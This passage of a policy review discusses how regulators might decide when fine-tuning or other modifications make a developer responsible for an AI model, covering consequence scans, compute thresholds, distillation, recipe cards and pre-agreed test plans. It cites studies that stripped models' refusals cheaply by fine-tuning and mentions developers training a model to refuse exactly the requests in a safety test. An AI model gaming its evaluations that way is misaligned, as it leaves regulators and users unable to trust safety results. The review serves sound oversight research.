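*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) proposed keeping the European Commission's one-third threshold and adding a "consequence scan". A modifier would take on a provider's duties if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major new or increased risk, unless extensive evidence showed otherwise.

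A consequence scan is a structured review of what could go wrong and who would suffer. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on text from a source known for hate speech would not.

| Modification | Does the modifier become a provider? |
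|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Usually not, unless the instructions introduce a major risk |
| Letting the model look up ordinary company documents | No |
| Letting it look up sensitive documents, such as nuclear safety data | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk |
| Light fine-tuning | Usually not, unless the scan finds increased risk |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Yes, even with little compute |
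| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Yes, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
| Removing safeguards by changing the weights | Yes |
| Training a small model to imitate a larger one | Yes, as the provider of a new model |

This test would cover the safety-removal studies, which the one-third rule misses, but it is weaker at catching accidental damage. Wang and colleagues, for example, weakened a Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless prompts with harmless answers, and someone scanning that dataset would probably find nothing wrong. A reviewer might notice incorrect advice about car maintenance in a dataset, but would be unlikely to predict that a model trained on it would suggest robbing a bank.

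Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that detecting a changed risk profile takes statistical testing. They considered requiring such tests after every fine-tuning run, but thought this would be too much for many small companies. The scan takes less work because it relies on what people can foresee from the data and the intended use.

For a minor change, the modifier would have to document the scan and the modification but would not have to test the model before release. A substantial change would require a risk evaluation proportional to the size of the change. These duties would replace the current system, in which a modifier has either all of a provider's duties or none. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a substantial modifier could also count as a manufacturer and have to pay for deaths, injuries and some other damage that the modified part causes.

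Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and modified models to decide who is responsible for a fault. If a car-insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers but the original model doesn't, whoever modified the model is responsible. This requires access to the original, so they also suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models. If a lab didn't submit its model, courts could presume that the original had the fault until the lab showed otherwise.

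### Choosing a trigger

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares many possible triggers for regulation. A good trigger should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many developers.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Easy to measure | Misses small runs that remove safeguards |
| Amount of data | Easy to measure and more precise than the technique alone | Misses small runs that remove safeguards |
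| Type of data, such as text on biological weapons | Targets a known danger | Hazardous biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Technique, such as any change to safety features | A fairly good sign of some risks | Ignores the size of the change, and new techniques may escape it |
| Size of the developer | Targets companies with the most resources | A poor guide to risk |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good sign of some risks | Nobody can measure it until after the modification |

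Because every trigger has a serious weakness, Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme that combines several. A modifier would answer three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the risk could now be unacceptable?

If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes, the modifier would have to register with an authority and show either that the change hadn't made the risk unacceptable or that extra safeguards or restrictions on use had dealt with the risk. Reasons for concern under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute.

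For the compute condition, the paper suggests starting as high as 10 percent of the threshold that brings original models under the rules. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so 10 percent would be 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 percent of the original compute, which is much stricter than the one-third rule even though the researchers call it high.

Under this scheme, someone who deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals would have duties regardless of how much compute they used. But a hospital that accidentally weakened the refusals by fine-tuning the model on its own records could truthfully answer no to both the second and third questions. It would discover the problem only by testing the model, and the scheme requires evidence only from modifiers who already have reason for concern.

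Williams and colleagues would delay this scheme and start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers. Those developers might, for example, have to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10 percent of the original compute, or carry out extra checks. Duties for modifiers would follow if modified models still caused enough harm.

### Closing gaps in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) addresses a different problem. A developer could pretrain a model with slightly less compute than a legal threshold and do the remaining training as fine-tuning. The paper discusses the threshold of 10^26 operations in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the same problem can arise under other laws.

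Their solution is to count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, whether in one run or several. The figure comes from a scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a fall of 2 percent. The compute needed for that is

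0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, or 14.4 percent more, which they round up to 15. By the same formula, adding a third more compute would reduce the error by about 4 percent.

This justification is clearer than the one the European Commission gives for one third, but it applies to general capability, not to refusals or propensities, and it treats fine-tuning as additional pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

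Few modifiers would face any cost from a threshold set at 15 percent of the original model's training compute. By one estimate, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so fine-tuning it past the threshold would cost over $15 million. Individuals and small companies rarely spend that much.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. This can save up to about 90 percent of the compute, so they suggest that regulators account for a saving of up to tenfold. A model distilled with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Under the Commission's current accounting, the compute behind the larger model does not have to be counted.

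A developer can also expand a trained model by adding parameters, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute before it answers can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. Adjusting for all this would make compute a better guide to capability but a much less simple measure, because the regulator would have to know how the developer built and uses the model, and choose conversion factors from wide ranges.

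### Changes outside the model

A company can change a chatbot's behavior without fine-tuning it, by giving it new instructions or documents. Whether this counts as modifying the model depends on how "model" is defined. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) defines a present-day AI model as trained parameters and an architecture. It defines an AI system as one or more models plus an interface and any other components, such as a system prompt or a database.

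This definition counts fine-tuning as a change to the model and a new system prompt as a change only to the system. A company that instructed a chatbot to deceive customers would therefore be held responsible under the rules for systems. Hacker and Holweg would sometimes treat such a company as the provider of a modified model. However, they agree that most problems with retrieved documents arise in the system, and they want model rules to apply only in catastrophic cases.

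The distinction has already mattered in a Chinese case about the app AlienChat, where the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, the court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because other parts of their system had elicited the behavior.

A clear boundary would mean that a company that only writes prompts doesn't have to study the rules for model providers. There is also no training compute to measure in these cases, because giving a model new instructions doesn't involve training it.

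### Recipe cards

Companies often repeat the same fine-tuning procedure, for instance for each new customer or each month's data. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (October 2026) defines a recipe as everything other than chance that determines the result, including the original model, the data, the settings and the software.

The researchers tested 36 recipes that train a model to detect false answers, using nine models and four amounts of data. They ran each recipe 59 times and counted a run as a failure if its accuracy was below 0.70. They averaged the accuracy on true answers with the accuracy on false answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The average score was above 0.70 for 27 recipes, but 15 of those failed in more than one run in ten.

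Developers rarely publish failure rates for fine-tuned models. Of 300 such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, none came with a failure rate, and only three had results from more than one training run. The researchers therefore propose a "recipe card" that lists the required score, the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate.

The bound is needed because a few successful runs could be luck. If a recipe fails 10 percent of the time, the chance that N runs all succeed is 0.9^N, which drops below 10 percent at N = 22. So 22 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 90 percent confidence, that the recipe fails at most 10 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1 percent with 99 percent confidence takes 459. If 3 of 59 runs fail, the observed failure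 rate is about 5 percent, but the upper bound at 90 percent confidence is 11 percent.

Training and testing 59 times is quick for small models. It took under 7 minutes for one of the smallest and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion parameters. Repeating the earlier worked example's fine-tuning 59 times would use about 1/170,000 of the compute used to train the original model. But a company whose single run costs $1 million would have to spend $22 million to make even the weakest of these claims.

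These runs measured accuracy on a task, not refusals. A card for refusals could require a model to decline at least 95 percent of a fixed list of harmful requests, and set an upper limit on how often runs miss that threshold. This may be useful because Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can noticeably change how often a model complies with unsafe requests. But failure rates for refusals could be quite different from those for detecting false answers.

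A card also applies only to the data its author used. One recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question-and-answer data but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. A lab that sells access to fine-tuning therefore couldn't issue one card for all its customers.

### A change plan agreed in advance

A change control plan like those for medical devices, with tests and pass marks agreed beforehand, could bring several of these ideas together.

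Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach from aviation. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft has to show how they affect the whole aircraft, not just that the wingtips are sound. The same principle makes sense for fine-tuning, because training a model on one subject can change its behavior in others.

Suppose a software company fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model every month on customer-support conversations. It could promise to use only that kind of data and one training method, to test every version before release, and to keep using the old version if the new one failed. It would also record every run, including the failures. The table gives possible acceptance criteria, with pass marks chosen for illustration.

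| Behavior | Acceptance criterion | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Declines at least 95% of 1,000 harmful requests | A judge model may count nonsense as a refusal, or a refusal may turn into harmful help |
| Excessive refusals | Declines at most 5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous | The result depends on which requests the testers choose |
| Dangerous capabilities | No clear rise on biology and hacking tests, even after testers remove the refusals | Better elicitation might reveal more |
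| Propensities | No clear rise in misaligned answers or in deception during tasks | Testers can miss misbehavior that appears only in other situations |

A test with more requests can detect smaller changes. If a model declines 95 percent of 100 requests, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a fall to 92 percent could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. As with medical devices, the company would compare each new version with both the original and the most recent earlier version.

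*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that a regulator could also make a proven limit on the failure rate a condition of acceptance. The company would then know roughly how often a version would fail, but would still have to test each one.

The company would run most of the tests itself, as medical-device manufacturers do, so someone else should approve the tests and pass marks. When customers fine-tune a model through a lab's online service, the lab could run the tests because it holds the weights. An outside auditor could repeat some of the company's training runs. If many of them failed, that would be strong evidence that the company's claimed failure rate was too low. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office would be the obvious authority to approve a plan, but it would probably need a new procedure for general-purpose models because the AI Act's exemption for planned changes covers high-risk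 systems.

### Staying just below a threshold

A developer could avoid the one-third rule by stopping training at 33 percent of the original compute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Companies have a financial reason to try this. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs.

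Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adding up all the runs, which would stop a developer from splitting one large modification into several small ones. A lab could still set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the lab to do. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to whoever has economic control of the work.

These measures would mostly matter for changes to a model's capabilities. Removing a model's refusals can take less than a millionth of the original compute, so someone doing that has no need to avoid the one-third threshold.

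Developers could evade a trigger based on LoRA or any other named technique, just as they could evade one based on compute. According to Yew and colleagues, seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops outside the rules. Developers could also train a model to refuse exactly the requests in a safety test, so testers would have to keep some requests secret and replace them regularly.

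### The burden on small developers

Williams and colleagues warn that testing every modification could drive small companies out of the market. They also warn that some might ignore rules they can't afford to follow, and that a regulator would struggle to supervise so many developers.

Hacker and Holweg would let small companies use the consequence scan, existing codes of conduct and documentation templates instead of the full procedure. The companies' liability for harm would generally stay the same. A complete exemption would be harder to defend, because Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for under $0.20.

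Sharing the cost of testing would help more. A lab that hosts fine-tuning could run the same refusal test on every customer's model, and a public authority could provide a standard set of tests for everyone else. Running a thousand requests through a small model is cheap, but designing good requests and checking the judge's decisions take expertise that most small companies lack. Tests for dangerous capabilities would still be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for models or data that give some reason for concern.

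### Unreliable safety tests

One objection to behavioral tests is that they may be so unreliable that a company could pass or fail by luck. Earlier sections describe many errors. For example, Llama Guard classified single-letter answers as dangerous, and one OpenAI model gave no misaligned answers to 44 questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

Running the same test on the original and modified models removes some of the error, because a judge that is too strict will usually be too strict with both. This comparison doesn't help when fine-tuning changes the form of the answers, as it did with the single-letter answers. People would have to read a sample of the replies. A result near the pass mark should lead to a repeat test, not an automatic decision.

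Compute estimates are more consistent than refusal tests, but they don't measure changes in behavior. Even a noisy refusal test would have detected the near-total loss of refusals that Lermen and colleagues produced, while a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute would not have.

### Modifiers whom no rule reaches

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without telling anyone. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they consider for original developers, such as monitoring customers and cutting off their access, would be impractical for open models.

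The rules could still cover companies that sell modified models, and sites that host them could ask for test results. People who modify models can also be sued or prosecuted after they cause harm, if they can be identified. None of these measures stops a private individual from removing a model's refusals and using it in secret.

For that case, the review has to happen before the original developer publishes the weights. The worst-case fine-tuning tests that Tse and colleagues propose would take place then, while the developer can still decide not to release the model.
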